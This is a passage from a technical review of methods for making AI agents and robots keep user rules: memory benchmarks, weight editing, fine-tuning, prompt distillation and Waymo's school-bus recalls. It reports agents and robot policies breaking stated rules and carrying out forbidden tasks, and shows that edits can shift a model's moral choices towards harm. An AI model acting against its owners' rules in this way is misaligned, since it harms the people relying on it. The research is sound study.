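*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on a similar skill, noticing that an old fact about a user no longer holds when nobody has said so. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, set within up to 150,000 tokens of conversation, and tests each with three prompts: a direct question about whether the old fact still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"), a request that wrongly assumes it does ("since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"), and an ordinary request whose answer depends on the change ("can you suggest a commute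 plan for this week?").

The table shows accuracy in percent. The first three columns cover scenarios in which both statements are about the same fact, such as where the user lives. The last column also includes harder scenarios, like the broken leg, in which a change in one fact undermines another.

| System | Direct question | Request with a false assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
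| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with the CUPMem memory system | 91.0 | 78.0 | 32.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the models tested without a memory system in May 2026. It almost always recognized an outdated fact when asked about it, but it accepted the same fact in most requests that assumed it was still true. A robot might likewise keep following an expired exception if its owner says "it's Friday, so I suppose the bins are going out."

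CUPMem is Chao and colleagues' own prototype. When new information arrives, it keeps stored memories, replaces them or marks them as out of date, instead of leaving this until someone asks a question. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of its lead over Gemini comes from rejecting false assumptions, and it did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, which are closest to real use.

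The assistant often failed even when the new information had been retrieved. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new evidence for 67.8% of ordinary requests, but the assistant still failed on 78.6% of those requests. The old and new memories appeared together, and nothing marked which was current.

STALE concerns facts about a user, not expired instructions, and it tests only the start of a temporary change. Once a broken leg heals, the assistant should suggest the bike again, but the benchmark ends before then. Some of its scenarios may also treat a temporary change as permanent. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The benchmark's correct answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, though the user might be on holiday.

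*PACMI* (2026), which proposes another memory system, notes that an outdated memory may stop guiding decisions but remain valid as a historical record. A robot can also use that record to restore the usual rule after a temporary exception. If it replaced "Thursday" with "Friday" and kept no history, it could not change the day back when the exception ended.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents act on what users leave unsaid. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space expects it to spare active projects and files without backups. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios, but the researchers had kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed. Users may also leave unsaid when a temporary change ends, but none of the benchmark's four categories is specifically about this.

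There is little direct evidence on whether agents return to their old behaviour when a temporary exception ends. Most of the experiments described so far end while the rule is still in force, and none gives an agent an instruction with an end date, lets the date pass and then checks for the old behaviour.

Such a test would also show whether agents keep track of dates. A language model has no clock, so it has access to the date only if the software includes it in the text. If a conversation contains "this Thursday" but no date, a model processing it a month later cannot determine which Thursday the owner meant.

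Having software delete the exception from the prompt may not be enough either, because the remaining text may still contain traces of it. The robot may have written "bins go out on Friday" in its own notes, or a summary may have recorded one week's change as a routine. A model that copies its earlier replies could then keep following the deleted exception.

One-off permissions need the same kind of test. An owner who says "you can put the soup pot on the stove tonight" has not agreed to leave it there tomorrow, but the robot now has an example of the owner approving it. A researcher could give the permission, wait a day, ask the robot to tidy the kitchen, and compare it with an identical robot that never received the permission. If only the robot that received the permission puts the pot on the stove, it has treated a temporary exception as a lasting change to the rule.

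## Editing a network to make it hold a rule

A rule in the prompt works only while it stays there and the model keeps responding to it. Model editing changes the network, usually by altering a small part of its weights, so the rule can't be lost when the prompt is summarized. Researchers developed most editing methods to update facts in language models, such as who holds an office, and most of the evidence is still about facts.

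### Changing one stored value

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the numbers representing the landmark's name, which usually stops the model from answering correctly. Then they restored the network's internal activations one at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the last token of the name did a lot to bring back "Seattle".

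Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats a weight matrix *W* in one of these layers as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is a list of numbers representing the Space Needle, and the value *Wk* is what the matrix outputs for it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the key over short texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" while leaving its idea of what the Space Needle is mostly unchanged. The new matrix is

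$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Here *C* summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. The formula makes *W'k* equal *v* exactly, and among all matrices that do so it changes the outputs for those ordinary keys the least. For any other input *x*, the output changes by

$$W'x - Wx = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

So every input receives the same change, scaled by how much it overlaps with the edited key. For example, suppose *W* and *C* are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and the edit sets the value for the key (1, 0) to (0, 1).

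| Input | Overlap with the key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The change in the last row is an unintended side effect of the edit. If inputs like (0.6, 0.8) were common, *C* would reduce the update's effect on them, but with only two dimensions the update would then affect another input. Keeping the output for (0.6, 0.8) unchanged would move the output for (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to keep an edit from affecting other inputs.

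In the original tests, 7,500 false facts were inserted into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases after editing, compared with 78.1% before.

### Finding a key for a rule

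The model processes the Space Needle's name whenever someone asks about it, but no phrase appears every time a rule about the stove applies. The robot may be carrying a bag, a cake tin or a clean pan, following any number of instructions, and the activations will differ each time. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments, takes its key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action. That works when the phrase is in the text, but a robot at the stove is processing a camera image and the instruction "put the shopping away", and neither contains the phrase "put anything on the stove".

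Engineers could collect a key for each situation, but the situations the rule covers look a lot like those it doesn't. The keys for a robot holding a bag beside the stove and beside the counter are probably similar. If *C* is the identity and both keys have length one, a dot product of 0.9 between them would mean that the edit also applies nine tenths of the change meant for the stove at the counter.

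It is also unclear what the new value should be. "Paris" is a definite answer, but the stove rule only rules out one option, and the right alternative depends on whether the counter is full. Editing in the rule also has to change a long series of movements, some of which begin in the hallway, while editing a fact only has to change what the model says.

Some rules do have a usable key, though. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) uses "prediction rule" to mean a way an image classifier's answer depends on something in the picture. The researchers wanted a classifier to recognize vehicles on snowy roads. They replaced the road with snow in one picture of a police van, then edited a layer so that the snow's representation, the key, produced the output the road had produced. Recognition improved for other kinds of vehicle too, while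 fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. The edit caused errors on only three of 246 ordinary test images containing snow.

They repeated this with many combinations, such as wooden wheels in place of normal ones. Editing with three examples from a single class often removed more than 20% of the errors in other classes. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those other classes than it fixed.

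This is real generalization from very little data, and it works because the network represents snow in much the same way whatever is driving on it. A stove is also visible, so engineers could try mapping the robot's representation of an empty stove to that of a stove covered in pans, to make it look for another surface in every task. None of these experiments tests this. The edit would change what the robot perceives, so it would affect cleaning and cooking as much as putting things down.

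### One rule in several forms

In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule had a formula, a description in words and a worked example. In one case, the geometric mean of two numbers became the square root of their sum, so the answer for 16 and 9 became 5. Tracing showed that formulas and descriptions depended most on early layers and worked examples on middle ones, so the researchers edited the two groups of layers separately.

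The table gives percentage scores for one model, Qwen2-7B. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads an edit over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

| Method | Rule consistent across its forms | Rule applied to numbers |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form edited on its own | 19.6 | 39.9 |
| Rule in the prompt, each form on its own | 29.1 | 50.6 |
| All three forms, edited in the same layers | 82.5 | 50.6 |
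| All three forms, edited in different layers | 87.6 | 64.6 |

Most of the gain in consistency appears once the edit includes all three forms, though the choice of layers, which Wang and colleagues emphasize, also helps with numbers. Edits seem to spread poorly from one form to another, so engineers have to write the rule into the network in each form they want. The researchers also left out "heavily conditional" rules, and rules of conduct always have a condition.

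Edits to facts have a similar weakness. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) reports a performance gap of up to 24% between questions about an edited fact and questions about facts that should follow from it. This is weak evidence about current models, because the tests used versions of GPT-2 that scored poorly even on questions about the edited fact. Some of the supposed consequences are also only likely. In one example, changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship is supposed to change her husband's nationality.

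An edited model that could recite the stove rule but didn't turn towards the dining table in time would be of little use.

### Realistic tests and repeated edits

Older tests overstated how well editing worked. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that many of them fed the model the correct answer token by token, had it predict only the next token each time, and cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. A model could start its answer wrongly, or add a wrong answer after the right one, and still score well. When edited models had to answer freely, six editing methods succeeded in correcting their mistakes 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average was about 10%.

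A robot always faces the harder kind of test, because each movement determines what it sees next.

The two-number example shows how a later edit can damage an earlier one. Suppose engineers make a second edit, setting the value for the key (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0). The formula does this exactly, but it also moves the output for the first key from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.16), which undoes much of the first edit.

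How quickly repeated edits damage a network depends on the method. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that by the 25th edit, ROME had lost its earlier edits and changed every unrelated answer tested, while MEMIT showed no such damage in the same test. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that networks edited with several older methods lost nearly all general language ability within about 4,000 edits, while its own method avoided a collapse through 20,877 edits.

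*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to the size of the accumulated change. In the simplest methods, the bound on that change grows in proportion to the number of edits. The paper's replacement method produces, after each edit, the same weights as solving for all the edits at once, and its bound doesn't grow. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, 91.3% of the edits still worked. The model scored 70.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits.

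But on the same set of facts, only 49.0% of the edits worked when the prompt was reworded, and the model kept its original output for only 8.8% of unrelated prompts. Both figures were already low after 1,000 edits, at 54.4% and 11.3%, so the later edits are not the main cause. A household needs perhaps a few dozen rules, so poor generalization and interference matter more than the collapse after thousands of edits. Even a few dozen may be too many for some networks. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped sharply within 50 edits in vision-language models, the basis of VLAs.

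Standard tests can also miss the damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits and then asked about unedited facts. For each question, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. MEMIT lowered the model's MMLU score only from 62.75% to 60.5%, but its accuracy with the documents fell from 59.2% to 45.4%. An office agent that had to decide which of two handbooks was current might become less accurate in the same way. In three of the five combinations of model and method, MMLU fell to the level of guessing, although tests of the edits still gave perfect scores.

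*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests why small edits have wide effects. Some directions in a network's activations normally carry almost no signal. If the usual size in one of these directions is 0.001, an edit that adds 0.01 there adds ten times the normal signal and distorts what later layers receive. The paper does not show that these weak directions carry important information. It shows more clearly that looking up the new fact and putting it in the prompt worked better than every weight-editing method tested.

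### Editing what an agent does

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used ROME and other methods to edit a model's behaviour. They took the key from a description of a situation, such as a moral dilemma, and set the new value so that the model chose a different action. Changing the weights usually worked, whether the new choice was kinder or more harmful. On models with downloadable weights, it worked better than putting the desired behaviour in the prompt.

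A single edit also shifted the model's moral choices in other scenarios. Because the stated objective was to leave all other outputs unchanged, this shift counts as interference, even when it makes the model kinder. If the edit was meant to teach a general rule, some of the shift would count as generalization. The experiment can't distinguish interference from generalization, because an edit to one scenario doesn't specify how broadly the rule should apply. All the scenarios were text, and the model described actions without carrying them out.

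Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a network's activations as the network runs, without changing its weights. Engineers usually compute the vector by recording activations under two conditions and subtracting one condition's average from the other's.

Srivastava and Aqlan, whose tests showed OpenVLA carrying out forbidden tasks, also tried to change its goal by editing its activations with steering vectors and patches. A patch replaces activations with those from a second run that uses the same image but a different instruction. An edit succeeded if the robot carried out the task in the other instruction.

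| Edit | Layer (of 32) | Attempts redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector at the words of the instruction | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors, and patches applied once | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| Patches at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Patches at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

The pattern follows from where the network holds the goal. At layer 8, the information that determines the first action token is still at the words of the instruction. From layer 16 onward, most of it is at the last token of the prompt. OpenVLA outputs a separate token for each dimension of a movement. A single patch at layer 16 shifted the first dimension 95% of the way to the other task's value, but shifted five others by at most 4%. The network could still use the unedited instruction to produce the later action tokens. The patch would have appeared successful if only the first token had been measured,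 much as in the tests that fed language models the correct answer.

These samples are small. Zero successes in 18 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%, and the edits mostly used three pairs of tasks in one simulated scene.

The edits also swap one known goal for another, which an owner could do more easily by changing the instruction. The most successful patch requires running the network with the other instruction at every step. None of the edits installs a prohibition. A vector for "not on the stove" would have to push the robot away from one outcome without choosing a replacement, and it would need a gate to determine when to apply it. The NegaAlign layers described earlier learned such a gate, but only for prohibitions the researchers already knew.

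### Taking an edit out again

A temporary exception needs an edit that engineers can remove. Steering is the easiest to remove because it leaves the original weights unchanged, so the software only has to stop adding the vector. A person or program still has to detect when the exception ends, for example when a holiday week is over.

If engineers add a rule by changing the weights, they can save the old weights first and restore them later to remove the rule. This is exact, but it also deletes every rule added in the meantime. They could instead save the change each edit made and subtract only the one they want to undo. This is exact for the most recent edit but can go wrong for earlier ones.

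Suppose the first edit in the two-number example was the holiday exception, and the second, made on Wednesday, was a permanent rule. On Saturday the engineers subtract the first edit. The permanent rule should produce (1, 0) but now produces (1.6, −0.6). The formula computed the second edit from weights that already contained the first, so part of the second edit compensates for a change that is no longer there.

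Editing "Thursday" back in isn't reliable either, because ROME would search for a value that produces the word, and that value may not be the original one.

The method from Liu and colleagues suggests a better way. For each edit *i*, let *kᵢ* be its key and *rᵢ* the difference between the value it requires and the original network's output. The total change to the weights is

$$\Delta = \Big(\lambda_1 \sum_i r_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda_1 \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top} + \lambda_2 K_0K_0^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

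where *K*₀ contains keys to protect, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between making the edits and protecting the rest. Every edit contributes one term to each sum. Engineers could therefore omit the exception's terms and recompute, which would give the weights they would have had without it. This needs a saved copy of the original weights and every edit's key and difference. It is exact only if those stay fixed, which rules out methods in which an edit to one layer alters the keys in the next. The researchers don't test removal.

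Another method, GRACE, stores edits separately from the original weights, so deleting one should be simple. But the edits had little effect beyond the original prompts in tests by Wang and colleagues. GRACE produced the edited answer for 92% to 95% of those prompts and only 1% to 2% of reworded ones.

None of these experiments tests whether the old behaviour returns after a temporary edit is removed. The recomputation would probably do best in such a test, but it relies on a list of current rules kept outside the network, and engineers have to rebuild the weights from that list whenever it changes.

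## Fine-tuning on a rule and its effect on earlier behaviour

Engineers can fine-tune a network on the stove rule by training it on examples of the robot holding bags, tins and pans near the stove and putting them somewhere else. Training adjusts whichever weights reduce the loss, so engineers don't have to find a single key that stands for the rule, as they would for a weight edit. The rule then no longer depends on the prompt. But somebody has to produce the examples, and the weights that change also control everything else the robot does.

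### Turning a spoken correction into training data

*Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes OLAF, a system that turns a person's words into training examples. The robot starts with a policy cloned from human demonstrations, 50 for each simulated task. A user watches it work, stops it when it seems about to fail, and types what it should have done, such as move left to reach the tomato sauce.

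People take a second or two to notice a mistake, so OLAF treats the robot's last few movements before the stop as the wrong ones. It gives GPT-4 the correction, the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, and a list of small movements, each in one direction. GPT-4 picks the movement that best fits the correction. OLAF adds that movement to each of the robot's last few actions and records the results as what the robot should have done. It then trains the policy by behaviour cloning on the original demonstrations and 100 of the robot's attempts altered this way. This is a form of DAgger in which a language model, guided by the user, replaces the expert.

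The table shows success rates in percent on four simulated tasks. All four policies also trained on the original demonstrations.

| The robot's attempts in the training data | Can | Threading | Square nut | Coffee machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.6 | 53.3 | 41.0 | 16.0 | 46.0 |
| Altered by GPT-4 without the user's words | 81.3 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 55.4 |
| Altered using short corrections | 82.6 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 57.4 |
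| Altered using detailed corrections | 84.6 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 51.0 | 63.8 |

Detailed corrections raised average success by 17.8 percentage points, but GPT-4 achieved 9.4 of those points without the user's words, by working out a better movement from the task and the positions. Short corrections such as "move closer to the cup" added only 2.0 points to GPT-4's 9.4, while detailed corrections added 8.4. The policy in the first row also learned from its own uncorrected mistakes, so the 17.8 points do not measure improvement over the robot's starting policy.

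In tests on a real robot arm, a person could also take over by remote control. OLAF succeeded in 25 of 34 trials on one task and 24 of 34 on another, compared with 12 and 18 for a policy trained on the same data without relabelling. The researchers trained each policy only once.

OLAF has two practical advantages over keeping the correction in a prompt. It uses the language model only during training, so the robot can choose each movement in under a tenth of a second, whereas a query to GPT-4 took one to five seconds. The retrained policy can also learn how the correction depends on the situation. If a user said "move left" because the sauce was on the left, the policy can learn to move towards the sauce, even when it is on the right.

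The stove rule would be harder to teach this way than a better grip on a can. OLAF alters only the last second or two before the stop, but when the counter is full, the robot has to turn towards the dining table earlier, while it is still in the hallway. The owner also can't correct the robot until it starts breaking the rule.

OLAF keeps the old demonstrations in the training data, which helps to preserve the robot's existing skills, but some of this robot's demonstrations show the behaviour that its owner now forbids. Suppose 50 old recordings show a bag going on the stove when the counter is full, and the owner's corrections add 10 that show it going on the table. If the policy's inputs are the same in both cases, the cloning loss is lowest when the robot chooses the table about 17% of the time (10 in 60). Engineers would have to find the old recordings that break the rule and delete or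 relabel them.

In later work, Physical Intelligence fine-tunes a second policy on recordings of people coaching π0.7. The recordings already contain the right movements, so no language model has to infer what the robot should have done. For coding agents, TellOnce turns users' corrections into automatic checks without retraining the model.

### Training on the sentence alone

It would take much less work to add the rule to the training data as text and let the network infer the behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of them, such as "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German to all questions", but included no examples of the chatbots' behaviour. They then prompted the model to answer an ordinary English question as Pangolin would, without mentioning German.

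Before fine-tuning, the model behaved correctly 2% of the time. After training on 300 copies of each description, it scored at most 6%, a difference the researchers attribute to grading noise. Training instead on 300 different wordings of each description raised the score to 17%. Some questions identified a chatbot only by the company that made it, so the model had to combine two facts from training. The best model scored 9% on these, even with examples of other chatbots' behaviour in its training data.

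The models learned to recall the descriptions much more easily than they learned to act on them. Even the smallest models could state what a chatbot was supposed to do.

Nothing in that experiment's training data contradicted the descriptions, whereas the stove rule contradicts months of recordings. Meinke and Evans (2023) studied this kind of conflict in *Tell, don't show*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant refused every question about a problem with a body part but answered questions about broken objects. They also included statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain other body parts. The training data therefore demonstrated the refusals but only described the exceptions.

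The statements had a statistically reliable but very small effect. Meinke and Evans describe it as equivalent to raising the chance of an answer from 1% to 3%. Even that seems too high, because the average change they report, 0.58 on a natural-log scale, multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise 1% to just under 2%. On a related task, using models with 330 million to 175 billion weights, the effect increased surprisingly little with model size.

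Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The results still show that the same sentence can have very different effects in the training data and in the prompt. A model can use a rule in its prompt directly to choose its next word. If the rule was only in the training data, the model has to retrieve it from its weights at the right moment, possibly without any cue in the prompt.

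Text in the training data can also affect what a model learns later. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, which had already been trained on the chatbot descriptions, to write film reviews. The reward was up to 1 for a positive review and an extra 10 for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. The model trained on the description of Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time. An otherwise similar model not trained on that description did not learn to answer in German.

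This could help teach a rule, because the text makes the right behaviour likely enough for the reward to reinforce. But after reinforcement learning, the model tended to answer in German, a behaviour meant for Pangolin, even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

### Distilling a prompt into the weights

Prompt distillation uses the model's response to a rule as the source of examples. Engineers run the model with the rule in its prompt and train a copy to behave the same way without it. If *k* is the rule and *s* the situation, they look for new weights *θ′* that minimize

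$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid k, s, \theta)\;\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid s, \theta')\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose an email agent asks before deleting anything in 95% of cases when the rule is in its prompt, and in 50% when it isn't. Training pushes the copy towards 95% without the rule in its prompt.

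This solves the main problem with training on the sentence alone, because the copy learns from behaviour. It can also limit interference if engineers include situations that the rule doesn't concern, where the prompted model mostly acts as before, and train the copy to do the same.

A model distilled from a prompted model also learns the prompted model's failures. Distilling the TellOnce agents, which often broke rules in their prompt, would preserve most of those failures unless engineers removed the bad examples first. A robot policy like OpenVLA, which usually carried out forbidden tasks, would provide very few examples of obedience to distil.

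Engineers also have to choose the situations and run the training again for each rule. Some researchers try to avoid this with a second network that takes a text and outputs a change to the first network's weights. To keep the output small, the second network usually produces two thin matrices whose product is the change. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers, but two matrices of width 8 together have only 65,536. Training the second network takes a lot of computation, but it happens once. After that, each new text needs only one run of the second network, and software can remove the change by subtracting it.

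That would suit the holiday exception well if the second network produced the right change, which depends on how it was trained. Training a network to convert task descriptions into weights does not train it to work out what a prohibition should change, just as training a VLA without negated instructions does not train it to interpret "not".

The wording of a rule also matters. *Self-CTRL* (2026) tests a method that trains a model's behaviour to match rules the model has stated itself. It reports that this training made a Llama model's behaviour easier to predict even for a predictor without access to the rule, whose accuracy rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. The paper attributes this to the vagueness of the stated rules, which led the training to push the model towards generally good behaviour rather than anything specific in the rule. It adds that the model may also have failed to apply its rules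 to inputs outside the training set.

### What the new training disturbs

A network that learns something new can lose abilities it had before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, an extreme form of interference. For example, the robot might learn the stove rule but no longer be able to fold laundry.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under the two main kinds of fine-tuning. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions or using software tools, and trained OpenVLA to pick up a can in simulation. In each case, some models learned from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success. They then tested abilities the training hadn't covered, which for the robot were opening and closing drawers.

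With reinforcement learning, the models improved at the new task while their performance on the old tasks stayed nearly the same. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting. In maths, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the old tasks. One of the old-task tests, IFEval, measures how well a language model follows instructions in its prompt, so fine-tuning an agent on one rule could make it worse at following the next rule it is told.

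The researchers looked for the cause in a much smaller network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any digit of the same parity as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. They then measured how well it still recognized clothing.

Forgetting depended on how far the network's answers to the new task had moved from its original answers. That distance, measured by KL, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers used the correct answers closest to those the network already tended to give.

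A model trained with reinforcement learning usually stays close to its old behaviour because training makes its own successful attempts more likely, and it already produced those some of the time. Worked examples can come from other sources, so they may show behaviour the model rarely or never produced. In a further comparison, a method that learned only from the model's successful attempts preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning did, which supports this explanation.

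The same reasoning applies to the stove rule. Suppose that when the counter is full, the old policy puts bags on the stove with probability 0.90, on the table with 0.08 and on the floor with 0.02. The last column gives KL(π‖π₀), the distance of each policy π from the old policy π₀.

| Policy | Stove | Table | Floor | Distance from the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
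| Closest policy that obeys | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| Copy of a demonstrator who always uses the floor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.91 |

Both new policies obey the rule perfectly. The first keeps the robot's old preference for the table over the floor, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning ends up at the closest policy of this kind. The second has picked up a habit that the owner never asked for. (The theorem measures KL in this direction, while the best predictor of forgetting used the reverse direction. Both predicted forgetting well in the small network.)

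The smallest possible distance is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the old policy would have obeyed the rule anyway. Here *q* is 0.10, which gives 2.30. If the robot had used the stove 999 times in 1,000, the distance would be at least 6.9. So if the pattern in forgetting also holds for rules, the rules that contradict the strongest habits will disturb other behaviour the most. Reinforcement learning would also be slow to teach such rules, because in this example only one attempt in a thousand would earn a reward.

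Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Their robot experiment used only one new task and one kind of old task, and none of their experiments trained a model on a rule. A rule can also interfere with behaviour much more closely related to it than the robot's drawer and can tasks were to each other. For example, the purchasing models fine-tuned to withdraw unsupported orders also withdrew orders that were still valid. Tests of old abilities therefore need to include cases that closely resemble those the rule covers but fall outside it. NegaAlign tried to protect old abilities directly, with a gate that lets ordinary instructions through almost unchanged.

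### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has spent more than a year trying to get its cars to obey one rule reliably. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to do so. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo updated its software on November 17 and said the cars then performed better than human drivers around school buses. In December it filed a voluntary recall of 3,067 vehicles for the fault.

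Cameras on the Austin school district's buses kept recording violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district counted five in November after Waymo wrote that updates were in place. Some may have happened before the update reached every car. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to the district's transport director, and by mid-January the total was 24.

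One of the January violations shows how hard it is to find the cause from outside. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on January 12. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

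This incident is poor evidence that the car lacked the rule or ignored it, because the car stopped and asked about the facts that decide whether the rule applies. A person was at least partly at fault, and the car's perception may have contributed, since it needed to ask.

Waymo explained the fault behind the recall differently. Its filing, which Koopman quotes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, says that a car yielding to a bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. If so, the car had rules for both yielding and clearing the way, and gave the wrong one precedence. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, objects that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or slowed down.

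Koopman also speculates that Waymo had switched to an end-to-end learned driving system, and that such systems are hard to correct in unusual cases. The design isn't public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the update retrained a network, changed hand-written code or did both. The case therefore can't show that fine-tuning failed to teach a rule. However, Waymo had a large engineering team and a clear legal rule to follow, and violations still occurred two months after it announced a fix.

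Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*), it said it had seen "material improvement" since the update and was reviewing what it had learned from the data collection with the district. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said none of the incidents had involved a collision and the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

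Koopman disputes the comparison with people. About 200 Waymo cars had 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, while Koopman puts the rate for Austin's human drivers at roughly 1%. But a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car, so Waymo looks worse when violations are counted per car than it would if they were counted per bus encountered. The district's figures on repeat offences are more informative. About 98% of the people cited in one semester did not receive a second citation, while Waymo's fleet kept receiving them.

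In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update may still have had an effect, because that count doesn't account for how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Later changes may have worked where the first one did not, but a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a measured rate of violations.

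On November 30, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two other faults. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Lane closures and hand signals are both temporary exceptions to the usual rules of the road. A software update can make the cars better at recognizing them, but it can't specify which lane will be closed tomorrow or when an officer will raise a hand.

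## Rules kept outside the network

Software can also store a rule as a separate statement and check it whenever the agent acts. This idea is almost as old as AI research.

### Programs that take advice

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program called the advice taker, which people would improve "merely by making statements to it". The program would store these statements as sentences in formal logic, draw immediate conclusions from them, and carry out any conclusions that were commands. An owner would only need to add one sentence about the stove for the program to deduce that a particular bag of shopping can't go there.

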